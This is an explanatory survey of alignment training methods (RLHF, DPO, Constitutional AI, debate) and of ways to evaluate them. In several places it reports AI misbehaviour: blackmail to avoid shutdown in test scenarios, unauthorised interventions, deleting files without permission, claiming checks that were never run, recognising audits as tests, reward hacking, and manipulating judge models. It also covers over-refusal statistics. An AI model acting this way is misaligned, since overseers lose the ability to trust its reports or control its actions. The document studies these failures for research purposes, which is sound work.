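# Comparing methods of training AI models to hold human values, including multi-agent methods

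## The methods and the kinds of comparison

Value alignment, or alignment for short, means making an AI model's behaviour fit intended human values. For language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, it is a stage of training that follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Learning to predict text well does not by itself make a model a good assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed this to the training objective, because continuing a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

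Developers have several ways of closing that gap. They can collect ratings from people, have an AI model do the rating under written principles, train on documents that explain a specification of good behaviour, or have models argue or negotiate with one another. Researchers usually compare these methods by name, but the names are a poor guide to how the methods differ, because each method combines choices about the feedback, the text that feedback is based on, the learning algorithm and the number of models.

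*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates the normative question of which values a system should follow from the technical question of how to train the system to follow them. Training methods answer the technical question, but someone still has to write the raters' instructions or the list of principles. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and did not claim that it captures human values more broadly.

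### Imitation and human feedback

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the limits of imitation. Good demonstrations are expensive, a fixed set of them does not adapt when standards change, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness often have no single correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one.

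Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits that asymmetry. It normally begins with an SFT model and then collects preferences. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, so a single ranking of nine answers yielded 36 pairs. These rankings, covering about 33,000 prompts, trained a reward model: a language model with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

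P(y₁ over y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A one-point lead means the rater picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them. A score of 4 from one reward model therefore can't be compared with a score of 4 from another.

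Then comes the reinforcement learning. The policy, meaning the model in training seen as a rule for producing answers, responds to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

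maximise E[ r(y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ).

The objective is expected reward minus beta times the policy's divergence from the starting model. Here π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and E is an average over prompts and the policy's answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) over the policy's answers, where π(y) is the probability of giving answer y to the prompt. It equals zero when the two models give every answer the same probability.

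Beta (β) sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities. The best policy under this objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp( r(y) / β ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1.

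The penalty is used because the reward model is an estimate that is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. A policy that drifts far enough will find bad answers that score well, which is called reward hacking. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. Some recipes still set beta to zero to leave more room for exploration. Two runs can therefore both be called RLHF but differ greatly in how strongly they optimize against the reward model.

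Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the dominant algorithm in early large-scale RLHF. It limits the size of each update and trains an extra network to predict the reward, so that the policy learns from the difference between the actual and predicted reward. Many papers call this network a critic, but it is unrelated to the critic in a debate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the extra network. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in its usual form, divides by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 1, 3, 3 and 5 get learning signals of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4.

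Both algorithms can use a reward from any source, such as a model of human preferences, an AI rater, or a program that checks mathematical answers. Liu and colleagues regard checkable rewards as a complement to RLHF, since a program that checks a sum doesn't measure tone or safety.

### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective and removes a step. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward:

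r(y) = β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z.

Z is the rescaling constant, a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, and estimating it is expensive. It depends on the prompt alone, however, and the Bradley–Terry model only ever uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. So Z cancels. What remains expresses the rater's choice through the policy's own probabilities, and the policy can train on it directly, with y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one:

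Loss = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − β log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ) ) ].

Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with each measured against the starting model. Pairs that the policy orders wrongly have a larger effect on its updates than pairs it already orders correctly.

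DPO and RLHF share an optimum if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters, but they can give different results in real runs, where data is limited and models are imperfect. Liu and colleagues report that the better choice depends on how expressive the models are, how much data there is and how badly the assumptions fail.

Standard DPO and PPO also differ in their training data, which the algebra does not show. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while PPO scores new answers from a policy that keeps changing. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) treats the source of the answers as a separate design choice, and iterative versions of DPO generate new pairs during training. Differences in results between PPO and standard DPO may therefore be partly due to whether the data is fresh or stale.

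### AI feedback and written principles

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model supplies the ratings. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two versions. Canonical RLAIF trains a reward model on the AI's preferences, then proceeds as in RLHF. Direct RLAIF skips the reward model and uses the AI rater's score as the reward.

Constitutional AI is the best-known method in the family. Anthropic developed it to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a constitution of 16 short principles, which the researchers admit they chose in an ad hoc way.

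In the first stage, critique and revision, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts that invited harm, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and typically complied. The researchers then asked the model to criticise its answer according to a randomly drawn principle and to rewrite it. Each of 182,831 prompts went through four such rounds. The researchers then used SFT to train a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

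The second stage replaces the human rater with a separate feedback model. The model from the first stage writes two answers to a prompt, and the feedback model receives both, along with a principle, as a multiple-choice question. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the feedback model assigns to the two options become the preference label. These labels train a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

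The process still relies on human feedback. The preference model was also trained on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and the model that wrote the first answers and the critiques had already been trained with RLHF.

### Where the extra models come in

Multi-agent methods differ in the point at which the additional models enter, and the word "debate" turns up at every one of them.

Some methods use several agents to produce the training signal for a single model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a method of this kind. Two agents take turns making short statements, a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and the agents train by self-play on this zero-sum game. The method is meant for questions too complicated for a person to judge directly, and it relies on each agent's incentive to point out flaws in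 the other's statements.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, applies debate training to mathematics problems. One policy acts as the solver in some episodes and as a critic of solutions in others. A weaker model, which is never updated, judges the exchange by voting eight times on whether the solution is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The baseline is direct RLAIF, which uses the same judge and the same kind of solver but no critic.

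*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds a comparison between those two, called consultancy, in which the model that produced the answer then argues for it unopposed. Without this comparison, it would be unclear whether a benefit from debate came merely from giving the judge more to read.

Multi-agent methods can also train agents to cooperate. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) gives two copies of one model conflicting personas, such as one focused on minimising cost and one on maximising quality, and has them negotiate over a dilemma for up to seven turns. An outside AI judge scores the settlement from 0 to 5, and a failure to agree scores zero. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) goes further and rewards both agents for the same thing, answers that are safe without being needlessly unhelpful.

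In other methods, the agents work together when the system is used, and usually nothing is trained. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question independently, then read one another's answers and revise their own. They mostly used three copies and two rounds. The debate has no judge or assigned sides, and the copies tend to converge.

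Several agents can also act as the judge. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews several such systems, including CourtEval, in which a grader scores an answer, a critic challenges the score, a defender argues for the answer, and the grader then revises the score. The agents don't have to discuss the answer with each other. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) replaces one large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families.

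A fair test needs a different baseline for each arrangement. A model trained through debate should be compared with one trained without a critic, with both answering alone. A group that answers together should be compared with a single model that uses the same amount of computation. A panel of judges should be compared with a single judge on how well each agrees with labels that people have reason to trust.

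These categories overlap. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), a team of judging agents debates the merits of pieces of writing, and its verdicts become preference pairs for training, so the judges are also a source of the training signal. Aligning a whole system of agents that work together is a separate problem, which Zeng and colleagues describe as an organisational matter of shared norms and coordination.

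### What changes when the name changes

Song argues that discussions of alignment focus too much on the optimisation algorithm, and divides the preparation of training data into stages: producing candidate answers, evaluating them, and converting the evaluations into a form the algorithm can use. The classification below uses the same approach, but lists the guiding text and the number of models separately.

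| Method | Who gives the feedback | What text guides it | What learns from it | How many models act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People, by writing answers | Instructions to the writers | Imitation | One |
| RLHF | People, through a reward model | Instructions to the raters | PPO or a similar algorithm | One |
| DPO | Whoever labelled the pairs | Instructions to the raters | The DPO loss | One |
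| RLAIF | An AI rater | The rater's prompt | Reinforcement learning | One, plus the rater |
| Constitutional AI | AI for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | Written principles | SFT, then reinforcement learning | One, plus the rater |
| Debate training | A judge who hears both sides | Prompts for the players and the judge | Reinforcement learning | Two roles in training, one model afterwards |
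| Multi-agent debate | The other agents, during the answer | The debate prompt | Nothing | Several, at every use |
| Multi-agent judge | The panel | Roles and scoring criteria | Nothing, unless the verdicts feed training | Several, on the scoring side |

The rows for RLHF and Constitutional AI differ in almost every cell, and the original experiment shows how much these differences can matter to a comparison. Bai and colleagues used the same prompts and reinforcement learning settings throughout, but their RLHF runs began from a pretrained model, while their constitutional runs began from one that had already been through critique and revision.

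The scoring standard had also changed. The raters who produced the older human harmlessness labels had simply picked the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasive refusals. The raters who scored the finished models had instructions to prefer answers that engaged and explained. This newer standard is defensible, and the constitutional method aimed to meet it, but the RLHF model was trained using the older labels. The source of the feedback is therefore only one of several possible explanations for any gap between the two models.

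Developers have since made comparison harder by mixing methods. Liu and colleagues note that many systems with AI feedback keep some human supervision to maintain quality. The negotiation training of Anantaprayoon and colleagues combines AI feedback, GRPO, a new scoring rubric, paired personas and a beta of zero. Its single-agent baseline was also trained on a different kind of question. Even the main version of InstructGPT combined PPO updates with continued pretraining.

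Published comparisons are therefore often between two complete training recipes. That is enough for a developer choosing between them, but it does not show which component caused the difference. That would require runs that differ in only one column of the table, which is hard to arrange. For example, Kenton and colleagues kept the judge and the starting policy constant and added a critic, but to keep the two-player game stable they also cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each training batch went to improving the solver.

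## Choosing what to measure

Even when researchers compare two complete training recipes, the result depends on what they measure. A model trained with one method can win more votes from users than a model trained with the other, yet be less truthful. Nearly every common measurement also has an easy trick that raises the score without improving the model, so anyone running a comparison needs several measurements and should know the trick for each.

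### Win rates and ratings

The pairwise win rate is the most common measurement. Two models answer the same prompts, and a person or a model judge picks the better answer to each prompt. A model's win rate is the share of prompts it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A model with 260 wins, 60 ties and 180 losses has a win rate of (260 + 30) / 500, or 58%.

Arena-Hard v2 (2025), a widely used automatic version, has 500 difficult user queries and 250 creative-writing ones. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), the judge drafts its own answer before comparing the two models' answers, and the usual score is a win rate against one fixed baseline model. The judge sees each pair in both orders. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the official judge is Gemini 2.5, but the documentation offers GPT-4.1 as an alternative, so two published scores may come from different judges. If almost every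 model beats the baseline, the win rates bunch near 100%, and *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) argues for a baseline of middling strength.

Rating systems combine many pairings into one scale. The Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF uses to link scores to raters' choices, also works with whole models in place of single answers and gives each model one rating. Leaderboards usually convert these ratings to the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, on which a model rated d points above another should win with probability

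P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

On 22 November 2026 the Text Arena, a public leaderboard built on users' votes, covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, according to its operator, Arena (2026). The top model had an Elo rating of 1,527 and the tenth had 1,501. Under the Elo formula, that 26-point gap gives the top model an expected win rate of only 54%. Elo ratings have no maximum, so models can't reach the top score as they can on an exam, but voters now barely prefer one leading model to another.

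A win rate measures which answers people prefer when they read them, so length, formatting and a confident tone can affect it. Arena notes that a long answer packed with facts can seem comprehensive and win the vote while introducing errors. Small gaps in win rate also mean little. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) puts the smallest detectable difference on Arena-Hard at about ten points, for 500 prompts and one judge.

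### Harmful answers and wrongful refusals

The harmless rate is the share of a model's answers that a judge rates harmless, usually on prompts that invite harm. A model can raise it easily by refusing. SimpleSafetyTests (2024) consists of 100 requests that a model should decline, so a program that always answered "no" would score perfectly. Leading models have little room to improve on such openly harmful requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that they reliably decline to help with weapons synthesis, exploitation and fraud. Jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request in role-play or unusual wording, are a harder test.

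Counting refusals is a poor substitute for judging harm. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran SimpleSafetyTests on four current models, Anthropic's models had low refusal rates because they steered users towards support services, which the classifier labelled as engagement even though the answers did not comply with the harmful request. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a finer scale, from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a shutdown that blocks even safe related requests. An answer that declines the exact request but offers a safe alternative scores 2.

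Testers use two sets of prompts so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. They record the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get real help, and the wrongful refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model turns down. XSTest (2023) supplies 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. *Blind Refusal* cites a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety score and wrongful refusal across 32 leading systems, so a good safety score by itself may largely reflect a general tendency to refuse.

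*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found that the classic tests of wrongful refusal are close to saturated. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research. According to its subtitle, refusal rate misranks the leading systems. It adds 15 requests that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time, which helps identify models that have a low refusal rate only because they refuse nothing.

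Evaluators also have to decide which refusals are wrongful. Older tests such as XSTest count a refusal as wrongful only if the request is plainly safe. *Blind Refusal* also counts refusals to help people get around unjust or absurd rules, so a model could score perfectly on XSTest and still do badly by this broader standard.

### Truthfulness and sycophancy

Truthfulness tests check a model's claims against evidence. Arena's version, introduced in July 2026, splits each answer into claims, uses search agents to estimate the probability that each is true, and favours the model with the higher average. Of the claims it checked in Text Arena conversations, 87% were true. A model can game the test by making no checkable claims, because under Arena's rules it then ties with a truthful opponent and beats an untruthful one. Arena therefore combines the factuality results with users' votes, which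 penalise empty answers.

A model can also be wrong without being dishonest. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner define deception as stating something the model privately knows to be false. They treat claims that a supplied source doesn't support as a separate failure, hallucination. MASK (2025) is one of the public benchmarks for deception. A method that only teaches a model more facts could raise its truthfulness score without making it more honest.

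Sycophancy means giving way to a user's stated belief at the expense of the truth. SycophancyEval (2023) includes conversations in which the user responds to an answer with "Are you sure?". Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found that its original scorer detects apologetic language but not whether the answer changed, so they added a second grader. *Narration-of-Thought* found the test saturated on its four current models. A stubborn model would also score well on such a test, so a fair version would include cases where the user is right and the model should change its answer.

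### Scenario tests and automated audits

Conversation tests can miss what a model does when it has tools and a goal. A scenario test places the model in a fictional situation where it has a chance to misbehave, such as an office where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The score is the misbehaviour rate, which is the share of runs in which the model misbehaves.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) collected 20 runs per model for each scenario and used GPT-5.5 to sort the transcripts by outcome. They consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank models. Under the 95% interval they use, zero incidents in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. They also searched for scenarios in which particular models would misbehave, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody found the scenarios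 it handles badly.

The older scenarios no longer distinguish between leading models. *Narration-of-Thought* replicated two from 2025 and found both saturated. The newer ones still do. In one about a research pipeline, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs.

Developers can lower a model's misbehaviour rate on a test by training it on near-copies of that test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *Teaching Claude Why*, and the rate fell on the test scenarios but not on held-out automated audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while removing little of it.

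An automated audit can test more situations. In Petri, an open-source tool first released by Anthropic, an auditor model receives a short brief, invents a situation, and simulates the users and tools over many turns with the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript on traits such as deception. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each worked through 181 briefs and three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per model. The absolute scores depend on how many briefs offer an opportunity for the behaviour, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models tested under the same setup.

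The audits detect large differences well. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared safe models with "abliterated" ones, which had their refusals removed, and Petri's "concerning" score was higher for an unsafe model than for a safe one more than 99% of the time. Ordinary training recipes produce much smaller differences. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on four versions of a chat dataset and ran 1,500 audits on each. The averages fell between 2.91 and 3.04 on a ten-point scale where lower is better, and the original model scored 2.82. The version with the lowest average beat one other by a detectable 0.12 points and was indistinguishable from the remaining two.

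Changes to the auditor can produce much larger differences than that. When Slater and colleagues gave auditors a real codebase for inspiration, one model's average reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they supplied records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark, another average rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Supplying only the benchmark's abstract produced most of that increase. A comparison of training methods therefore has to use the same judge and the same auditor model, instructions and materials throughout.

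Models can also do well on an audit by recognising it as a test. Anthropic cut signs of test-awareness in Claude models by a median of 47% by making the briefs more realistic and adding a filter to the auditor. However, some models then missed the opportunity to misbehave, because it came later and among duller material. A low misbehaviour score can mean that a model behaved well, recognised the test or missed the opportunity, and someone has to read the transcripts to tell which. In 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs and announced an add-on that runs tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

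Petri has no single pass mark that leading models could all reach, but scores for particular behaviours can still sit at the bottom of the scale. Reward hacking scored there in half of Slater and colleagues' pairings of auditor and tested model. Data from real use avoids some of the artificiality of testing. In October, Arena (2026) published an Alignment Index covering 27 models and 90,000 real agent sessions, in which leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have done checks they had never done.

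### Opinion, ability and diversity

Many moral and political questions have no agreed answer, and researchers may want a model to reflect the disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims: presenting the range of defensible views, adopting a named group's perspective on request, and matching how common each view is in a population. Opinion-match measures usually test the third aim. They compare the model's probability for each survey answer with the share of people who chose it.

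A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distribution of people's answers and the distribution of the model's answers. It is the square root of the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If people split 60/40 on a question and the model splits 90/10, the distance is about 0.30. If the model always gives the majority answer to that question, the distance is about 0.49.

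*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reduced the distance between models' answers and survey answers by 8% to 26% compared with an earlier method, on GlobalOpinionQA (2023) and the newer VITAL. This suggests there is still room to improve on these tests, at least for the open models of up to 14 billion parameters that it used. A method can score well by copying survey percentages, including the prejudices they reflect, without being able to explain any of the views.

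Alignment training can also damage a model's other skills, so researchers rerun ability tests afterwards. Chen and colleagues used MMLU (2021), a multiple-choice exam, along with tests of arithmetic and instruction-following. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test fell entirely below the original model's. This rule can miss real losses on small tests because their confidence intervals are wide. Leading models now score near the maximum on MMLU, but it remains useful for small models like the ones in this experiment. Anthropic acknowledged that the passing methods may have harmed untested abilities.

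Answers often become less diverse too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) lists alignment training among the known causes of models giving similar answers to open-ended questions. NoveltyBench (2025) samples k answers to one prompt and counts how many are distinct, as *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) explains, so ten answers containing four different ideas would score 4. Leading models have not saturated it, but incoherent answers can raise the score. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) found that diversity correlates negatively with a test of general ability, at −0.32 on NoveltyBench and −0.59 on the Hivemind benchmark. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) sensibly measures diversity and quality together.

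### Combining the scores

Suppose method A scores 95 for harmlessness and 60 for helpfulness, and method B scores 85 and 80. A third model refuses everything.

| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 95 | 60 | 77.5 | 75.5 |
| Method B | 85 | 80 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Let w be the weight on harmlessness in the weighted average. A scores higher than B when 95w + 60(1 − w) > 85w + 80(1 − w), which simplifies to w > 2/3. The useless model scores highest when w exceeds about 0.92, including when harmlessness is the only axis.

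*A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) lists other ways to combine objectives. Multiplying the scores, as in the geometric mean, sharply lowers the result when any one score is low, and the refusing model gets zero. A safety gate first excludes models below a minimum harmlessness score. With a minimum of 90, B is excluded and A wins on helpfulness, but with a minimum of 80, B wins.

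Researchers can also keep the scores separate and look for Pareto-optimal models. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. All three models here qualify. Even the one that refuses everything does, because no other model scores 100 for harmlessness. This test rules out clearly inferior models but gives no basis for choosing among the rest.

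The units matter as much as the weights. Chen and colleagues take the gap between the starting model's score and a perfect score on each test, and use the fraction that training closes as the result. If the starting model had scored 80 for harmlessness and 50 for helpfulness, A would close 75% of the harmlessness gap and 20% of the helpfulness gap, and B would close 25% and 60%. A now has the higher average, 47.5% to 42.5%, with equal weights and the same underlying results. The two methods tie under the geometric mean, which Chen and colleagues use. Arena gives factuality a default weight of 25% in its combined ranking and lets readers see how the order changes with other weights. Any comparison that reports a combined score should also let readers see the effect of other weights, and should print the separate scores.

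### Why the training reward cannot be the final measure

A reward model's score is the sum of true quality and error. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Answers that score four points above the mean are then expected to be only two points above the mean in true quality. Selecting for high scores is enough to produce this gap, and reward hacking during training widens it.

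Switching to a different model judge may not solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with rewards from a judge based on Qwen3-8B. The trained model scored 90.8% for creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts on Arena-Hard v2, ranking second on both lists. Athene-V2-Chat, a much larger model, scored 24.2% and 14.3%. In the Text Arena, where people vote, Athene ranks 281st and the untrained Llama model 354th. Training may well have improved the small model, but a jump this large more plausibly reflects a style that several model judges overrate.

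Choosing among methods by their scores creates a milder version of the same bias. Chen and colleagues note that their best result is inflated because it was the highest of roughly 150 scored attempts. They used a held-out benchmark to pick the method for further testing, then ran Petri, which they had not used to select anything. The final measure should be independent of both the training reward and the choice of method, and it should include human judgements if it is used to support broad claims about quality.

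### From the question to the measurements

The question behind a comparison determines the main measurement, and the companion measurement should catch the easiest way of gaming it.

| Question | Main measurement | Companion measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Which model do users prefer? | Win rate or Elo rating from human votes | Truthfulness and answer length |
| Is the model safer without refusing too much? | Attack success rate and wrongful refusal rate | Helpfulness on ordinary requests |
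| Is it more honest? | Deception and sycophancy tests | Share of questions answered, and response to valid corrections |
| Does it behave well as an agent? | Misbehaviour rate in scenarios unlike the training data | Automated audit with identical settings, plus a reading of transcripts |
| Does good behaviour extend beyond the training examples? | Held-out test that played no part in choosing the method | Score on cases like the training data, to show the gap |
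| Does it reflect a population's views? | Distance from a named survey's answers | Quality of its explanations of those views |
| What did alignment training cost? | Ability tests before and after, with confidence intervals | Diversity and quality of open-ended answers |

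## Checking the scorer and the margin of error

Most comparisons of training methods use a language model as the judge, because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. Adding prompts reduces random sampling error but doesn't remove the judge's biases, which keep pushing the result in the same direction. The error bars in a results table normally cover only sampling error, so they can be narrow even when the judge's bias has made the result wrong.

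### Position, length and formatting

Many judge models favour whichever answer comes first. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert human verdicts, and showed them every pair in both orders. It measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 8.3.

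This net figure hides some of the instability. Suppose a judge picks the answer shown first in both orders on 30% of pairs, and the answer shown second in both orders on 10%. Its verdict reverses on 40% of pairs, but the answer shown first wins 60% of the time, a net bias of 10 points above an even split. Direct counts of reversals are high. The eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026) had an average error of 31.4% when the order changed, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of pairs in one set of long answers. Repeating the question in the same order does not expose the problem, because a judge that always picked the answer shown first would give the same verdict each time.

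The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested a rule under which a verdict stands if the two runs agree, and otherwise the pair counts as a tie. This cancels any bonus for position but also discards some real preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four families of open models as judges, and verdicts reversed on 55.4% of pairs. If that many pairs become ties, the win rate moves sharply towards 50%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that position bias occurs mostly when the two responses are similar in quality. Two training recipes applied to the same starting model will often produce such pairs, so a report should give the share of ties that came from reversals.

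Studies disagree on whether judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the verdict (less than 0.011 for every judge). Soumik lengthened answers to about 2.8 times their original length without improving them. The share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, was +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown no length bias in Norman and colleagues' larger study, so the difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement. Soumik used only 50 pairs, but that test is closer to the case that matters here, in which one training method makes answers longer without improving them.

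A length-controlled win rate tries to remove the effect. The analyst fits a model of the judge's choices such as

P(A beats B) = σ( a + b · d ),

where d is the difference in length and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The corrected win rate is σ(a), the prediction for answers of equal length. If a is 0.08 and length adds 0.24 on a typical pair, a raw win rate of about 58% falls to 52%. The correction can go too far, because some answers are longer for good reason. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and rank all eight answers to each. Doubling an answer's length went with a gain of 1.31 places, but completeness was one of the criteria, and a review by physicians was still unfinished.

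Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. When AI judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown (with headings, bullets and bold type), their bias towards markdown ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Style control adds formatting features to the length model above.

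### The judge's own family

Judges also favour their own answers. Ansari and colleagues measured this bias by comparing the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge's win rate for its own answers can't show this bias, because those answers may deserve to win. For example, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first, and Opus's bias was only 0.97 places.

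The researchers had hidden the models' names, so the judges were responding to something in the text. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge, and adjusting for this cut the family effect in their data by 61%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared pool. Self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden, but labels marking a set as the judge's own or another's still shifted the scores. This is a good reason to hide names, even though hiding them is not enough to remove the bias.

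Awuni and colleagues found that the bias extends to models in the judge's own family, which got 6.7 percentage points more support from that judge than from the others, with a range of 3.4 to 8.4 points across families. That difference is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic leaderboard. The make-up of the panel of judges changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced by family.

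If two methods start from the same model, much of this bias should cancel, but not if one of them learned from ratings or example answers from models in the judge's family, which can easily happen with RLAIF. The remedy is to add a second judge from a family that had no part in training either model, and to report the two judges' results separately.

### When training exploits the judge

Even an unrelated judge can fail once a policy has optimised against a similar one. A small policy in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* scored about 90% for creative writing on Arena-Hard v2 in this way. The paper used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Policies trained against small judges that gave a score directly earned ever higher rewards, but the reference judge's scores eventually fell, which is ordinary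 reward hacking. Other small judges reasoned in writing before scoring, and policies trained against the best of these kept improving according to the reference judge too.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policy had learned to write text that manipulates judges instead of serving the user. The manipulation also worked on Arena-Hard, which has different prompts, scores answers in pairs and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. A version of the policy trained with a pairwise judge kept its high score under style control. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target the manipulation did not stop it.

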